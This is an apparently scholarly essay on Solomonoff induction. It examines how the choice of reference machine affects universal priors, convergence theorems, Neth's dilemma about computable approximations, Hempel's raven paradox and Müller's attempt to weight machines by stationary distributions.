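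A component's weight grows by a factor equal to its probability for the data divided by ξ's, however we write the mixture. The ratio of posterior to prior is therefore the same measure of support in both versions, and the weight of Z doubles in the limit in each. But comparisons with a rival change. Ten 0s favour Z over the fair coin by 1024 to 1, and over the blend by only about 2.25 to 1.

The largest weights the components have in any version of the mixture can't be the probabilities of competing hypotheses, because they add up to 1.9 (0.5 for Z, 0.5 for F and 0.9 for B).

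### Rewriting a real universal prior

Levin's list contains every lower semicomputable semimeasure, including blends like B and the universal mixtures themselves, so real universal priors are even easier to rewrite than the toy one. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) uses this freedom in a proof about predictors that put a further prior over universal machines so that they can learn from a collection of separate sequences.

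Take a universal mixture ξ, and let c be any other universal mixture. Since c is on ξ's list, it has some positive weight there. Subtract a small amount δ from that weight and rescale what is left. The result, ξ′, is also a universal mixture, and

$$\xi = (1-\delta)\,\xi' + \delta\,c$$

Expanding c into its own components gives a mixture over the whole list in which ξ′ has a weight of at least 1 − δ and everything else, including "always zero", shares the remaining δ. We can make δ as small as we like, so for any universal prior we can choose a version in which the weight of "always zero" stays below one in a million however many 0s arrive, while the predicted chance of another 0 approaches 1.

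Treating each program as a hypothesis raises a similar problem. A universal machine can imitate another universal machine that imitates a third, so, as Young notes, infinitely many code words make it run the same machine. No single program for "always zero" can end up with more than its share of the combined weight of all programs that print 0s forever. Only the whole family of inputs with the same code word can behave like a fair coin, since a single program that copies its input has to contain every toss. This family is a component.

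*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) assigns weights to positions in a list, with 2^(−K(i)) as the standard weight for position i. The same semimeasure may appear at more than one position, so we can add up the weights of all the positions it occupies. This accounts for exact duplicates, but not for a blend such as B, which isn't a duplicate of Z.

Some mixtures can be written in only one way. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that if the order of the digits makes no difference to their probability, the distribution is a mixture of coins with fixed chances. The weights on the coins are unique, because no such coin is a mixture of the others. If we excluded mixtures from the components of a universal prior to get the same uniqueness, only distributions that are certain of a single infinite sequence would remain. Even the fair coin would be excluded, because it is a mixture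 of these, so we would be back to treating hypotheses as sets of sequences.

What counts as a hypothesis matters to anyone who wants to know how well supported a theory is, but people who want only predictions can ignore the question. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, quotes Solomonoff's remark that he liked Carnap's method because it went "directly from data to probability distribution" without considering theories.

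### Machines, mixtures and dominance

Every universal mixture is also the prior of some machine, so machines and mixtures define the same class of priors. To build a machine for a given mixture, Wood and colleagues write each component's weight as a sum of powers of 1/2 and give the component one code word for each power. A component with weight 5/8, which is 1/2 + 1/8, gets one code word of one digit and another of three digits. There are always enough code words because the weights add up to at most 1.

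They also consider a larger class, the universally dominant priors, which includes every lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others. Some of these are not universal mixtures. We can construct one from any universal prior by changing the probabilities of a first 0 and a first 1 to 1/2 each and halving the values of all longer strings. The result still dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure, with smaller constants. But its probabilities for the first digit add up to 1, which can't happen in a universal mixture. As Young explains, the list of machines includes one that never prints anything, and any positive weight on it leaves less than 1 for the first digit.

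A dominant prior therefore doesn't have to contain every hypothesis as a component, even though it never assigns data a much lower probability than any of them does. Wood and colleagues point out that dominance is enough to prove that predictions converge, and they ask whether the additional properties of universal mixtures have any benefit.

### Does simplicity do any work?

A well-known argument uses the universal prior to justify Occam's razor. Predictors based on this prior favour simple continuations of the data, meaning those with short programs. These predictors are also reliable in almost every case, since their predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever the source is computable. The conclusion is that predictors that prefer simplicity are reliable.

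Sterkenburg objects that the equivalence between machines and mixtures lets us describe the same predictors without mentioning simplicity. They are the predictors that give positive weight to every source that a program can approximate from below. In these terms, the argument's conclusion is that predictors that assume a computable source are reliable if the source is computable. This is true, but it gives us no reason to prefer simple hypotheses.

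It is also a special case of a general fact about Bayesian prediction. If a Bayesian predictor gives positive weight to every hypothesis on a countable list, and the true source S is on the list, then its expected total error exceeds that of a predictor who knows S by at most −log₂ W(S), where W(S) is the weight of S. The error on each outcome is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave it. If S has a weight of one in a thousand, the extra error is at most about ten bits, whether the description of S is long or short.

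Even the rule that shorter programs weigh more depends on how we describe the prior. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) proves that the class of priors stays the same if we replace the fair coin that generates the machine's input with any computable distribution that gives each infinite sequence probability zero. Suppose the coin lands on 1 two-thirds of the time. The program 0 then has a weight of 1/3, while the longer program 11 has a weight of 4/9.

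In a later chapter, *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Sterkenburg attributes the reliability of these predictors to dominance and says it isn't clear what Occam's razor adds. Hutter partly agrees. In *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors*, he describes Solomonoff's prior as implementing Occam's razor, but says the "essential assumption" is that the class of hypotheses contains the true distribution.

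Simplicity affects the size of the error, even if convergence doesn't depend on it. Suppose we number the sources and give the n-th a weight proportional to 1/n². For source number 2^1000, the error bound is then about 2,000 bits. With a universal weight, the bound is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the number 2^1000, which is far fewer on any ordinary machine. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) makes the general point that weights based on a universal machine never fall below those from any other computable representation by more than a constant factor.

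This is a good argument for universal weights if we compare weights one at a time, but it is less convincing for predictions. The mixture with weights proportional to 1/n² has every universal mixture among its components, including the one that favours simplicity. If that component has weight w, the total error of the whole mixture is at most −log₂ w bits greater than the component's own. So ignoring simplicity adds at most a constant to the total error. That constant may be large, so a preference for simplicity could help a lot with short data. But another reference machine would change what counts as simple by a constant of the same kind. Sterkenburg makes the related objection that every computable predictor favours what is simple by some measure of description length, so the advice to weight hypotheses by simplicity is empty until someone says which measure to use.

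Sterkenburg doesn't think the assumption of computability is easy to defend as a claim about nature. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* suggests that it makes more sense as a limit on the methods people can use, and that the universal predictor would then be the best anyone could do. The 2026 chapter argues that this doesn't work either. Hilary Putnam showed that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, because we can always defeat it by calculating its prediction at each step and choosing a digit to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2. Universal priors avoid this argument because we can only approximate them from below. Their predictions are ratios, and we can't approximate these even from below, so the universal predictor isn't one of the methods it is supposed to match.

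### Black ravens

Treating a hypothesis as a set makes its support independent of how we write the mixture, but the support can still be surprising, as in Carl Hempel's paradox of confirmation. The paradox starts from Jean Nicod's criterion that seeing an F that is G supports the hypothesis that all Fs are G. A black raven should then support "all ravens are black". But this hypothesis is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green apple should support it too.

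Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, record each observation as one of four symbols: a black raven, a non-black raven, a black non-raven or a non-black non-raven. Their hypothesis H is the set of all sequences, finite or infinite, that contain no non-black raven. Their first example starts with three possible worlds. One, with probability 1/2, contains only non-black non-ravens. Another, with probability 1/4, contains only black ravens. The third, with probability slightly less than 1/4, starts with a black raven and continues with non-black ravens forever. Adding a small amount of an ordinary universal prior makes the mixture universal. If that amount is 1%, the probability of H is at least 75% at the start and at most about 53% after a black raven. It falls because the raven rules out the world without ravens, which had supplied most of the probability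 of H.

This happens at some point on every machine. At each step, Leike and Hutter divide the programs that have been right so far into five groups and add up the weights within each group.

| | Wrong about the next observation | Right about it | Print nothing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never print a non-black raven | A | C | E |
| Eventually print a non-black raven | B | D | (none) |

Before the observation, the odds of H are A + C + E to B + D. Afterwards they are C to D, so the observation lowers belief in H exactly when AD + DE is greater than BC.

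Suppose the observations follow a computable sequence in which every raven is black. C stays above a positive constant and D shrinks towards zero. A program that first predicts wrongly at step t has to specify t, so A and B are both about 2^(−K(t)), up to constant factors. AD therefore eventually becomes smaller than BC, and the outcome depends on E.

Some short programs in E start from a simple number n and print the sequence correctly until they reach a later step t that has no description shorter than log t bits. They then search forever for such a description and print nothing more. These programs are short because they only need to contain n, not the much more complicated t, so E is large compared with A and B at step t. D shrinks too slowly to compensate, so DE exceeds BC. This happens for infinitely many values of n, so under M, belief in H falls infinitely often, even if every observation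 is a black raven. Normalising M removes E, and from some step onwards every observation raises belief in H.

The infinitely many falls in H's probability seem to have little to do with ravens. A program that stops before printing a non-black raven counts as agreeing with H. Each observation therefore tells us both that the sequence hasn't ended and what comes next. Learning that the sequence hasn't ended counts against H because it rules out programs that would have made H true by stopping. On a computable sequence, learning what comes next always counts in favour of H from some point on, but infinitely often it doesn't count enough to offset the evidence against H.

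Another violation occurs even with the normalised prior. Suppose the observations follow a computable sequence in which things other than black ravens keep appearing, such as an endless run of green apples. Leike and Hutter prove that at some steps, seeing a black raven instead would have lowered belief in H. By then the predictor assigns the pattern, and therefore H, a probability close to 1. A black raven would break the pattern, and a fixed share of the programs that break it there go on to print a non-black raven. By inserting black ravens at such steps, we can also build an incomputable sequence on which belief in H under the normalised prior falls infinitely often.

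These results apply to sequences that follow a rule. If each observation is instead a random choice among the three permitted kinds, then AD, DE and BC all shrink at the same rate, and whether belief in H rises or falls depends on the machine and the data. Belief in H still approaches 1, but more slowly than any computable rate.

Leike and Hutter conclude that Nicod's criterion is at fault. They cite an example by the statistician I. J. Good, in which one possible world has 100 black ravens and a million other birds, and another has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. If we think the two worlds are equally likely and a bird chosen at random is a black raven, the probability that all ravens are black drops from 50% to about 9%. The example refutes Nicod's criterion as a general rule without needing a universal prior.

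A defender could limit the criterion to people with no background knowledge. This would exclude Good's example, which starts with detailed knowledge of two possible worlds. The theorems don't refute this narrower version either, since the violations they guarantee on every machine come after long runs of data. A first black raven lowers belief in H on the machine built to produce that result, but may raise it on another.

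The claim that Solomonoff induction avoids Hempel's paradox also needs qualifying. The theorem for the normalised prior applies to every computable sequence without non-black ravens, including an endless run of green apples. In that sequence, from some point on, every green apple raises the probability that all ravens are black. This seems reasonable, since each apple makes it more likely that only green apples will ever appear, but Hempel found this conclusion paradoxical.

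### Theories that make the same predictions

Two hypotheses that fit the data equally well keep their prior odds. If they make the same predictions about every possible observation, no evidence can change those odds. In the toy example, programs 00 and 01 start with equal weights, and their weights always stay equal.

Newton believed in absolute space, but his laws predict the same relative motions whether the solar system is at rest in it or moving at a constant velocity. Suppose a program for the moving version has to include this velocity, which makes it 30 bits longer. That program then starts with about a billionth of the weight of the program for the version at rest, and no astronomical observation can change this ratio. On a machine whose programs use some non-zero velocity by default, the moving version could permanently have the greater weight instead.

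Two theories can also make different predictions for a while and then agree forever. For example, one coin might be fair on every toss, and another fair on every toss except the first, when it lands on 0 with probability 0.9. A first toss of 0 favours the unusual coin by 1.8 to 1, and later tosses don't change this. We can't separate the two hypotheses by treating them as sets of infinite sequences either, because any set that has probability 1 under one coin also has probability 1 under the other.

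The two versions of Newton's theory are the same hypothesis if hypotheses are sets of possible observations. They also define the same semimeasure, so they can differ only as programs or as positions in a list with repetitions. Someone who thinks a theory has no content beyond its predictions can accept this and say there is no disagreement to settle with evidence. A realist, who thinks that one version is true and the other false, can get a difference in support only from the prior. The error bounds for universal prediction give no reason to prefer either version, because replacing one with the other changes no prediction.

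## How much the choice of machine matters, and whether evidence removes it

Advocates of universal priors usually respond to the worry that support depends on the reference machine by pointing out that the priors from any two machines differ by at most a fixed factor. Enough evidence, they argue, outweighs that factor. There are proofs of both claims, but they don't establish how much evidence is enough, and they concern priors that nobody can compute.

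### The invariance theorem

The fixed factor comes from the invariance theorem, which has a short proof. Let U and V be two reference machines. V is a monotone machine, so it is on the list of machines that U can imitate, and it has a code word there. Suppose this code word is c bits long. If a program p makes V print x, then the code word followed by p makes U print x. The shortest program for x on U is therefore at most c bits longer than the shortest one on V:

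$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$$

Since each extra bit halves a program's weight, the same step gives a constant with which one universal prior dominates another:

$$M_U(x) \ge 2^{-c}\,M_V(x)$$

Swapping the machines gives the same inequalities with another constant, c′. The two translation constants are the numbers of extra bits each machine needs to run programs written for the other. They depend on the machines but not on x.

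With Hutter's constant of 100 bits, the weights of a hypothesis on two machines can differ by a factor of 2^100. If a change of machine shifts the odds against a hypothesis by that factor, 100 observations that each favour it by 2 to 1 will offset the shift. For example, 100 zeros are enough if the hypothesis is "always zero" and its rival is a fair coin. If each observation favours the hypothesis by only 1.1 to 1, we need 728, and observations that fit both hypotheses equally well don't help. A change of machine can also raise one hypothesis's weight while lowering the other's. With constants of 100 bits in both directions, the odds can then shift by as much as 2^200, which doubles the number of observations needed.

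### Machines with chosen preferences

It is easy to build a machine on which "ten 0s, then 1s" is simpler than "always zero". Machine G reads the first bit of its input. If this bit is 0, G prints ten 0s and then 1s forever. If it is 1, G runs an ordinary reference machine U on the rest of the input. G is universal because it can imitate every machine that U can, with one extra bit at the front of each code word. G is one of the machines that Neth calls "gruesome", and building it doesn't require recoding any observations.

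Suppose that on U the hypothesis "always 0" has weight 2^(−20) and "ten 0s, then 1s" has weight 2^(−40). After ten 0s, the odds on U are about a million to one in favour of "always 0". On G, the weights are 2^(−21) and slightly more than 1/2, so the odds are about a million to one in favour of the switch to 1s.

If the eleventh digit is a 0, it rules out G's special program. For strings that begin with eleven 0s, G's prior is exactly half of U's, so the two machines make identical predictions from then on. A single digit has removed a disagreement of about a trillion to one. But if G's designer had put the switch after a million 0s instead of ten, the first million observations would not have corrected the bias at all.

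The same trick works for any data and any prediction. Let x be a string we have observed and y a continuation we want the machine to predict. If its input begins with ten 1s, the machine runs U on the rest. Otherwise it prints x, then y, then 0s forever. The probability that random input doesn't begin with ten 1s is 1023/1024, so M(xy) is at least that large. Since M(x) can't exceed 1, the machine's probability for y given x is also at least 1023/1024.

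Hutter accepts that predictions from a short string x can be arbitrary. One remedy he favours is to put our existing knowledge, perhaps all of science, in front of x, because a given machine's peculiarities affect its predictions less when the string is long. This helps someone who chose the machine before acquiring the knowledge. But the construction above works for x of any length, so whatever prediction we choose, some machine makes it from the whole scientific record.

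Rankings of simplicity are just as easy to arrange. Given any finite list of strings, in any order, we can build a machine that outputs them on the programs 0, 10, 110 and so on, and runs U on inputs that begin with a longer run of 1s. On this machine, the strings go from simplest to most complex in the order we chose. There are infinitely many versions of U to start from, so infinitely many reference machines produce any given ranking of a finite set. Likewise, if a question has finitely many possible answers, then however much data we have, infinitely many machines make any given answer the best guess.

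A machine built to predict y after x may have a large translation constant in one direction. It needs only ten extra bits to run U's programs. But it prints xy after reading a single bit, so U needs about K(xy) extra bits, measured on U, to run the machine's programs. If U has no short program for xy, this number is large, which is a possible reason to call the machine unnatural. The same test wouldn't exclude a machine that predicts a switch after a million 0s, because an ordinary machine has a short program for that sequence.

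### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

In 1978 Solomonoff proved that the predictions of every universal prior approach the true probabilities, if a computable distribution μ generates the data. Let w be a constant with which M dominates μ, so that M(x) ≥ w·μ(x) for every string x. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, give Solomonoff's bound for binary sequences as

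$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} E_\mu\Big[\big(M(0|x_{<n}) - \mu(0|x_{<n})\big)^2\Big] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{w}$$

Here x_{<n} stands for the digits before the n-th, and E_μ is the average over the sequences that μ generates. Since w can be about 2^(−K(μ)), the right-hand side is about (ln 2)/2 times K(μ), up to an added constant.

The bound follows from dominance, which implies that ln(μ(x)/M(x)) is at most ln(1/w) for a string x of any length. The average of this logarithm is the sum, over all the digits, of the relative entropy between the true probabilities and M's predictions. Each relative entropy is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities of a 0, so the squared differences sum to at most half of ln(1/w).

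If a change of machine adds 100 bits to K(μ), the bound rises by about 35. A prediction that is off by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the total, so the increase allows about 139 more predictions that are off by that much, or almost 3,500 more that are off by 0.1. Because the total is finite, the errors shrink to zero with probability 1. Two universal priors that both approach the true probabilities also approach each other.

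Hutter and Muchnik add that the total error is unlikely to be far above its bound. They measure error with the Hellinger distance, which adds up the squared differences between the square roots of the two predictors' probabilities. The expected sum of these distances is at most ln(1/w), and the probability that the sum reaches ln(1/w) + c is at most e^(−c/2). If w is 2^(−100), the expected sum is at most about 69, and the chance that the actual sum reaches 90 is less than 1 in 20,000.

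Solomonoff's theorem has a simpler version for sequences that involve no chance. If a k-bit program computes the sequence, the probabilities that M leaves for anything other than the correct next digit add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) gives this bound and also proves upper bounds on the errors for sequences with only a partial pattern. For instance, each digit in an even position might repeat the digit before it, while the digits in odd positions follow no rule. Earlier work had shown that a normalised universal predictor learns the predictable digits in such sequences, but the proof relied on an unpublished result and gave no rate. The new bounds matter because Solomonoff's theorem assumes that a computable distribution generates the whole sequence, and real data may contain regularities without meeting that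 condition.

The theorem also covers only predictions, and the rewritten mixtures showed that predictions can be accurate even if the true hypothesis has little weight. It limits the total error but not when the errors occur. If the data are a billion 0s followed by 1s, M may predict almost perfectly for a billion digits and then make a large error.

### Exceptions with probability zero

Convergence with probability 1 still allows exceptions whose total probability under μ is zero. One might hope that the only exceptions are sequences that look atypical of μ. For example, a fair coin could land on 0 forever, and a universal predictor would then expect more 0s instead of giving each side a chance of 1/2.

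The standard definition of a typical sequence is Martin-Löf randomness. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if it passes every statistical test of a certain computable kind. Levin found an equivalent condition, that M never exceeds μ by more than some fixed factor on the sequence's initial segments. The endless string of 0s fails this condition for a fair coin, because the probability of its initial segments halves with each digit while M's value for them stays above a positive constant.

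Hutter and Muchnik prove that some universal semimeasures fail to converge even on a sequence that is Martin-Löf random for a fair coin. They start with a universal prior M and build a sequence α one digit at a time. The n-th digit is 0 if M assigns at most 2^(−n) to the resulting string, and otherwise it is 1. This keeps M low enough along α to make the sequence random. They then define another semimeasure, ν, that spreads its weight evenly over all sequences that come before α in dictionary order. Wherever α has a 0 followed by a 1, ν gives the 0 conditional probability 1, because a 1 there would put the sequence after α.

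A mixture of 8/9 ν and 1/9 M is still universal. At each such position, it gives the 0 a probability of at least 2/3, although the true probability is 1/2. These positions make up a lasting share of the digits, so the error persists.

Hutter and Muchnik leave open whether any universal prior converges on all random sequences, so their result doesn't show that such convergence depends on the machine. They do construct an approximable predictor that converges on all of them, but it is not universal. The sequence α is uncomputable, and a fair coin produces it with probability 0. Still, the result means that we can't replace "with probability 1" by "on every random sequence" in a theorem about all universal priors.

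### Fixed evidence and freely chosen priors

Norton has an argument against relying on evidence to remove the effect of the prior. Bayes' rule for two hypotheses says that

$$\frac{P(H_1|E)}{P(H_2|E)} = \frac{P(E|H_1)}{P(E|H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

Suppose the evidence increasingly favours H₁, so that the likelihood ratio keeps growing. At any stage, this ratio still has a definite value L, so a prior ratio of r/L gives a posterior ratio of r, whatever r we choose. Norton calls this a "competing indelibility theorem". He directs it at subjective Bayesians who hope that the evidence will eventually wash out the opinions in their priors.

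Choosing the machine gives people almost as much freedom as choosing the weights directly. Suppose the evidence is a run of 1,000 zeros, which favours "always zero" over a fair coin by 2^1000 to 1. Machine C copies the rest of its input if the first bit is 0, and runs the universal machine U on the rest if the input begins with 1,010 ones. On any other input, it prints 1s forever. The fair coin has a weight of about 1/2 on C. If "always zero" has a weight of 2^(−20) on U, its weight on C is 2^(−1030). After 1,000 zeros, the coin still has about 500 million times as much weight on C as "always zero".

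Solomonoff's theorem applies to C as well. The odds become even after 1,029 zeros, and after twenty more they are about a million to one in favour of "always zero". If a machine required a longer run of 1s before running U, it would take more zeros for the odds to favour "always zero", but they eventually would.

Both theorems are true, and they don't conflict because we choose the machine and the number of observations in a different order. In Solomonoff's theorem, we choose the machine and the source first. For any given margin, there is then, with probability 1, a number of observations after which the predictions stay within that margin of the true probabilities. In Norton's argument, we choose the number of observations first, and some prior still gives the wrong answer after that many. No single number of observations is enough for every machine, so there is no definite stage at which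 the choice of machine becomes irrelevant.

Norton's order is the relevant one when we ask how strongly our current evidence supports a hypothesis, because that evidence is fixed. His argument is less worrying for someone who chose a machine before seeing the data, since nobody picked that machine to defeat the evidence. But this person can't tell whether the data have already overcome the machine's biases, because that would require knowing roughly how complex the true source is on that machine, and there is no general way to compute this complexity, K.

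We could limit the problem by allowing only machines whose translation constants to and from U are at most 100 bits. Solomonoff's bound would then allow about 35 extra error for each of them. But this doesn't limit how late an error can come. One of the permitted machines might strongly favour a switch to 1s after 10^1000 zeros, since that number has a short description, and we would never see enough digits to test it.

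Norton discusses a similar restriction for subjective Bayesians, who could require people to choose their priors responsibly. The philosopher Abner Shimony defended a version of this view called "tempered personalism". Norton replies that further evidence is presumably what makes such a requirement reasonable, so a judgement of support again comes from outside the calculation.

### Neth's dilemma

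The convergence theorems apply to priors that nobody can compute. Defenders usually respond that we can approximate these priors. Neth argues that this response conflicts with the appeal to convergence, because different computable approximations may never agree.

The convergence result he uses is stronger than Solomonoff's. A prior p is absolutely continuous with respect to another prior p′ if every event with a positive probability under p also has a positive probability under p′. The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that, in this case, the probability is 1 under p that the total variation distance between the two updated priors will shrink to zero as evidence accumulates. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event, however far in the future.

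Universal priors meet this condition in both directions if we treat them as distributions over finite and infinite outputs. Random input to U begins with V's code word with probability 2^(−c), and U then prints whatever V would have printed. Any event that is possible for V's output is therefore possible for U's. Neth grants for the sake of argument that this long-run agreement provides a kind of objectivity, though it doesn't determine what we should expect after a short run of green emeralds.

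An approximation to the uncomputable prior might spend a limited time searching for short programs and use the best ones it finds. Solomonoff thought of the prior itself as a "gold standard" for practical methods to aim at. Neth requires only that an approximation be computable, so that it can be used, and that it obey the axioms of probability, to rule out a Dutch book.

Putnam's diagonal argument against computable predictors also shows that any such distribution p gives probability zero to some computable sequence. This diagonal sequence starts with a 0 and continues at each step with the digit that p considers less likely, or a 0 if there is a tie. Since p is computable, so is the sequence, and p's probability for its first n digits is at most 2^(−(n−1)), which goes to zero. (If a program can calculate p only to within a small margin, it can always find a digit with a probability of at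 most 0.6, and the product still goes to zero.)

Laplace's rule of succession is an example. After one 0, it gives another 0 a probability of 2/3, so the next digit in the diagonal sequence is 1. The two digits are then tied, so a 0 follows, and the sequence alternates forever as 010101... Laplace's rule never learns this simple pattern. A second prior that puts weight 1/2 on the alternating sequence and 1/2 on Laplace's rule can learn it. The table shows the probability that each prior gives to the correct next digit.

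| Digits seen | Next digit | Laplace's rule | Laplace's rule mixed with the alternating sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.778 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.929 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.954 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.984 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.9998 |

As the shared evidence grows, the mixed prior becomes almost certain that the digits will alternate forever, while Laplace's rule always gives this probability zero, so their disagreement increases. The mixed prior also gives probability zero to its own diagonal sequence, which begins 00110101.

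These two priors are much cruder than a serious approximation to Solomonoff's, but the same thing can happen with any pair of computable priors, because one may give a positive probability to the other's diagonal sequence. Absolute continuity then fails, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem no longer guarantees agreement. Neth cites a proof by the philosophers Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if p is not absolutely continuous with respect to p′, then p gives a positive probability to polarisation, in which the total variation distance approaches 1. In the example, the mixed prior initially gives polarisation a probability of 1/2.

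The two priors may come from applying the same approximation method to a natural machine and a gruesome one. They may also come from applying different methods to the same machine, so agreeing on a machine wouldn't settle the matter.

Defenders of universal priors who use computable approximations therefore can't promise that evidence will eventually remove the effects of their choices. Insisting on convergence for every computable pattern means keeping the uncomputable prior, which can't guide a scientist or an AI system.

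### Replies to the dilemma

One reply is to accept only approximations that are absolutely continuous with respect to one another. An easy way to arrange this is for everyone to mix the same list of computable distributions, such as all those that a program can calculate within some time limit, and give each a positive weight. An event then has positive probability under one mixture exactly when it has positive probability under all of them, so the weights make no difference in the long run.

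Neth objects that all the permitted priors would then give probability zero to some of the same computable sequences. This assumes something about the world beyond computability, and Solomonoff's prior was supposed to avoid such assumptions. Sterkenburg calls a predictor universally reliable if it converges to correct predictions on all computable patterns, and by Putnam's argument no computable predictor does. So the objection is right, but it applies to every method anyone could use. A shared time limit may be an acceptable assumption for reasoners who couldn't calculate the excluded patterns anyway. But their eventual agreement then comes from the list they share, and people with different lists may never agree.

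Weak merging is a less demanding kind of agreement, in which only predictions about the near future have to converge. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) characterises weak merging between computable priors in terms of the sequences that count as random for each prior. The paper uses these sequences to make a prior's inductive assumptions precise. The alternating sequence isn't random for Laplace's rule, and on that sequence the two priors in the table disagree even about the next digit.

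A defender could instead lengthen the search for programs as more data arrive, so that the approximation approaches the universal prior instead of stopping at a fixed distance from it. Putnam's argument still applies if the search time follows a computable schedule. The whole procedure, including the schedule, is then a computable predictor, so we can construct a diagonal sequence in the same way, on which the search never catches up with the data.

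Neth considers another defence, on which a person's real prior is the uncomputable one and the approximations are only tools for calculating and reporting its values. He concedes that this would avoid the dilemma if it were possible to have such a prior. But a physical agent can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior, and it is hard to say what would make it true that an agent had the uncomputable one. If two people say they have the same universal prior but always act on different approximations to it, the prior they claim to share doesn't help them settle their disagreements.

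The dilemma raises no new difficulty for subjective Bayesians, who already accept that priors contain personal assumptions. Neth quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who wasn't troubled that honest people who communicate freely might still disagree. But subjective Bayesians often say that different priors will converge under mild conditions, and Putnam's argument limits this claim. Every computable prior excludes some computable sequence, so two people who use such priors can count on agreeing only if they share assumptions about which sequences to exclude.

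## Proposals for choosing a machine or doing without the choice

Because there is no definite point at which evidence removes the effect of the reference machine, several writers have addressed the choice of machine directly. Some look for a machine, or a weighting of machines, that everyone could accept. Others let people choose different machines and make weaker claims about the results. Norton gives up on a universal inductive logic.

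### Natural machines

Most programmers would say that a machine with "ten 0s, then 1s" built in is less natural than an ordinary one. Rathmanner and Hutter see the main difficulty as agreeing on a formal definition of "natural".

One proposal is to choose a small machine. John Tromp's binary lambda calculus, for example, is a minimal language whose programs are strings of bits, and an interpreter for it written in the language itself takes only a few hundred bits. But the size of an interpreter depends on the language we write it in. If a language has a built-in instruction for interpreting its own programs, its interpreter can be very short, however strange the other instructions are. It seems fairer to compare machines by how hard it is for them to simulate each other.

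In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Markus Müller considers a machine that prints a string s of a million random digits if its input is 0, and runs an ordinary machine U on the rest of its input if the first bit is 1. Like the tailor-made machines in the previous section, this machine is much harder to imitate than U. It needs one extra bit to imitate U, but U needs about a million to imitate it. Müller's idea is that unnatural machines are hard to imitate, so we could weight each machine by how often other machines imitate it when they run on random input.

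He defines the weights with a random walk. After a machine has read one bit, it treats the rest of its input as some other machine would treat a whole input. If the first machine is universal, at least one of the two possible bits leads to a universal machine. The walk starts at any universal machine, and at each step a coin toss supplies the next bit, which determines the next machine. If only one bit leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that one. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, wherever it started, these shares would be a stationary distribution. We could then use them as weights to average the priors of all the machines, and the average would not depend on anyone's choice of machine.

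Müller proves that the walk over all universal machines has no stationary distribution. He constructs an infinite series of universal machines Q₁, Q₂, Q₃ and so on. Machine Q_i reads i bits. If they are all 0, it behaves like U, and otherwise it behaves like the next machine in the series. Q₁ therefore leads to Q₂ with probability 1/2, Q₂ leads to Q₃ with probability 3/4, and Q₁₀ leads to Q₁₁ with probability 1023/1024. The probability of moving up the series forever is the product of these probabilities over the whole series, about 0.289.

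Whenever the walk reaches Q₁, it has at least a 28.9% chance of never returning to an ordinary machine. If it does return, it can reach Q₁ again, because every universal machine can imitate Q₁. Eventually it leaves for good, and the probability of its being at any particular machine after n steps goes to zero as n grows. Müller compares Q₁ to a computer virus because each machine in the series mostly imitates slightly modified copies of itself.

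Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, every machine in the set behaves like one particular universal machine once a reset word, such as 111, appears in its input. Wherever the walk is, the next three bits are 111 with a probability of at least 1/8, so the walk keeps returning to that universal machine, whose weight is at least 1/8. But the weights depend on the reset word and on somebody's choice of the machine to return to.

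The weights might not favour natural machines either. Müller shows that in any set with a stationary distribution, the ratio of two machines' weights has limits that depend on how many bits each needs to imitate the other. If such a set contained both U and the machine with s built in, the limits would allow U's weight to be anywhere from half the other machine's weight to about 2^(1,000,000) times it.

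### Renaming the outputs

Müller's other proof shows more clearly why the method fails. Suppose a computable, reversible rule renames output strings. Applying the rule to the outputs of every machine doesn't change the number of bits each machine needs to imitate another. A stationary distribution over all universal machines would therefore have to give each machine the same weight as its renamed version, and each string the same probability as its new name. Since a suitable rule can turn any string into any other, all strings would have the same probability. That probability would have to be zero, because there are infinitely many strings.

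The same reasoning shows that no smaller set of machines is uniquely natural. If a set of machines has a stationary distribution, the set of their renamed versions has one too, with the same weights. Restricting the set can still remove part of the dependence on the choice of machine. For instance, suppose a set has a stationary distribution and contains, for every machine, another that prints the opposite digits. Then 10111 and 01000 get the same probability.

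Müller concludes that every attempt to remove machine dependence must fail, because we always have to choose an encoding. For example, we could write down the exact state of a box of gas by listing all the positions first or all the velocities first, and these two encodings differ by a computable renaming.

This conclusion goes beyond the theorems, which concern one method of weighting machines. The argument covers any method that ignores what the strings stand for. A method that used their meaning could give a machine more weight than its renamed version, but it would first need a preferred way of describing the world, which is the problem Goodman raised with "grue".

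The length of the prefix one machine needs to imitate another can't distinguish an ordinary machine U from its grue-like counterpart. Let U′ run U and flip every output digit after the tenth. Any prefix that makes U imitate U′ also makes U′ imitate U, because flipping the digits twice restores them, so the two translation constants are equal. Müller's first example was different because the unnatural machine contained a million bits of data that U lacked.

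Averaging over small machines runs into the same difficulty. Hector Zenil, Fernando Soler-Toscano and Jean-Paul Delahaye have estimated the probabilities of short strings by running many small Turing machines and counting how often they output each string. A machine with two symbols and n states has 2n rules. If each rule either writes a symbol, moves left or right and picks the next state, or writes a symbol and halts, there are (4n + 2)^(2n) machines. There are 10,000 machines with two states, about 11 billion with four and about 27 trillion with five, so an exhaustive count can't go much further.

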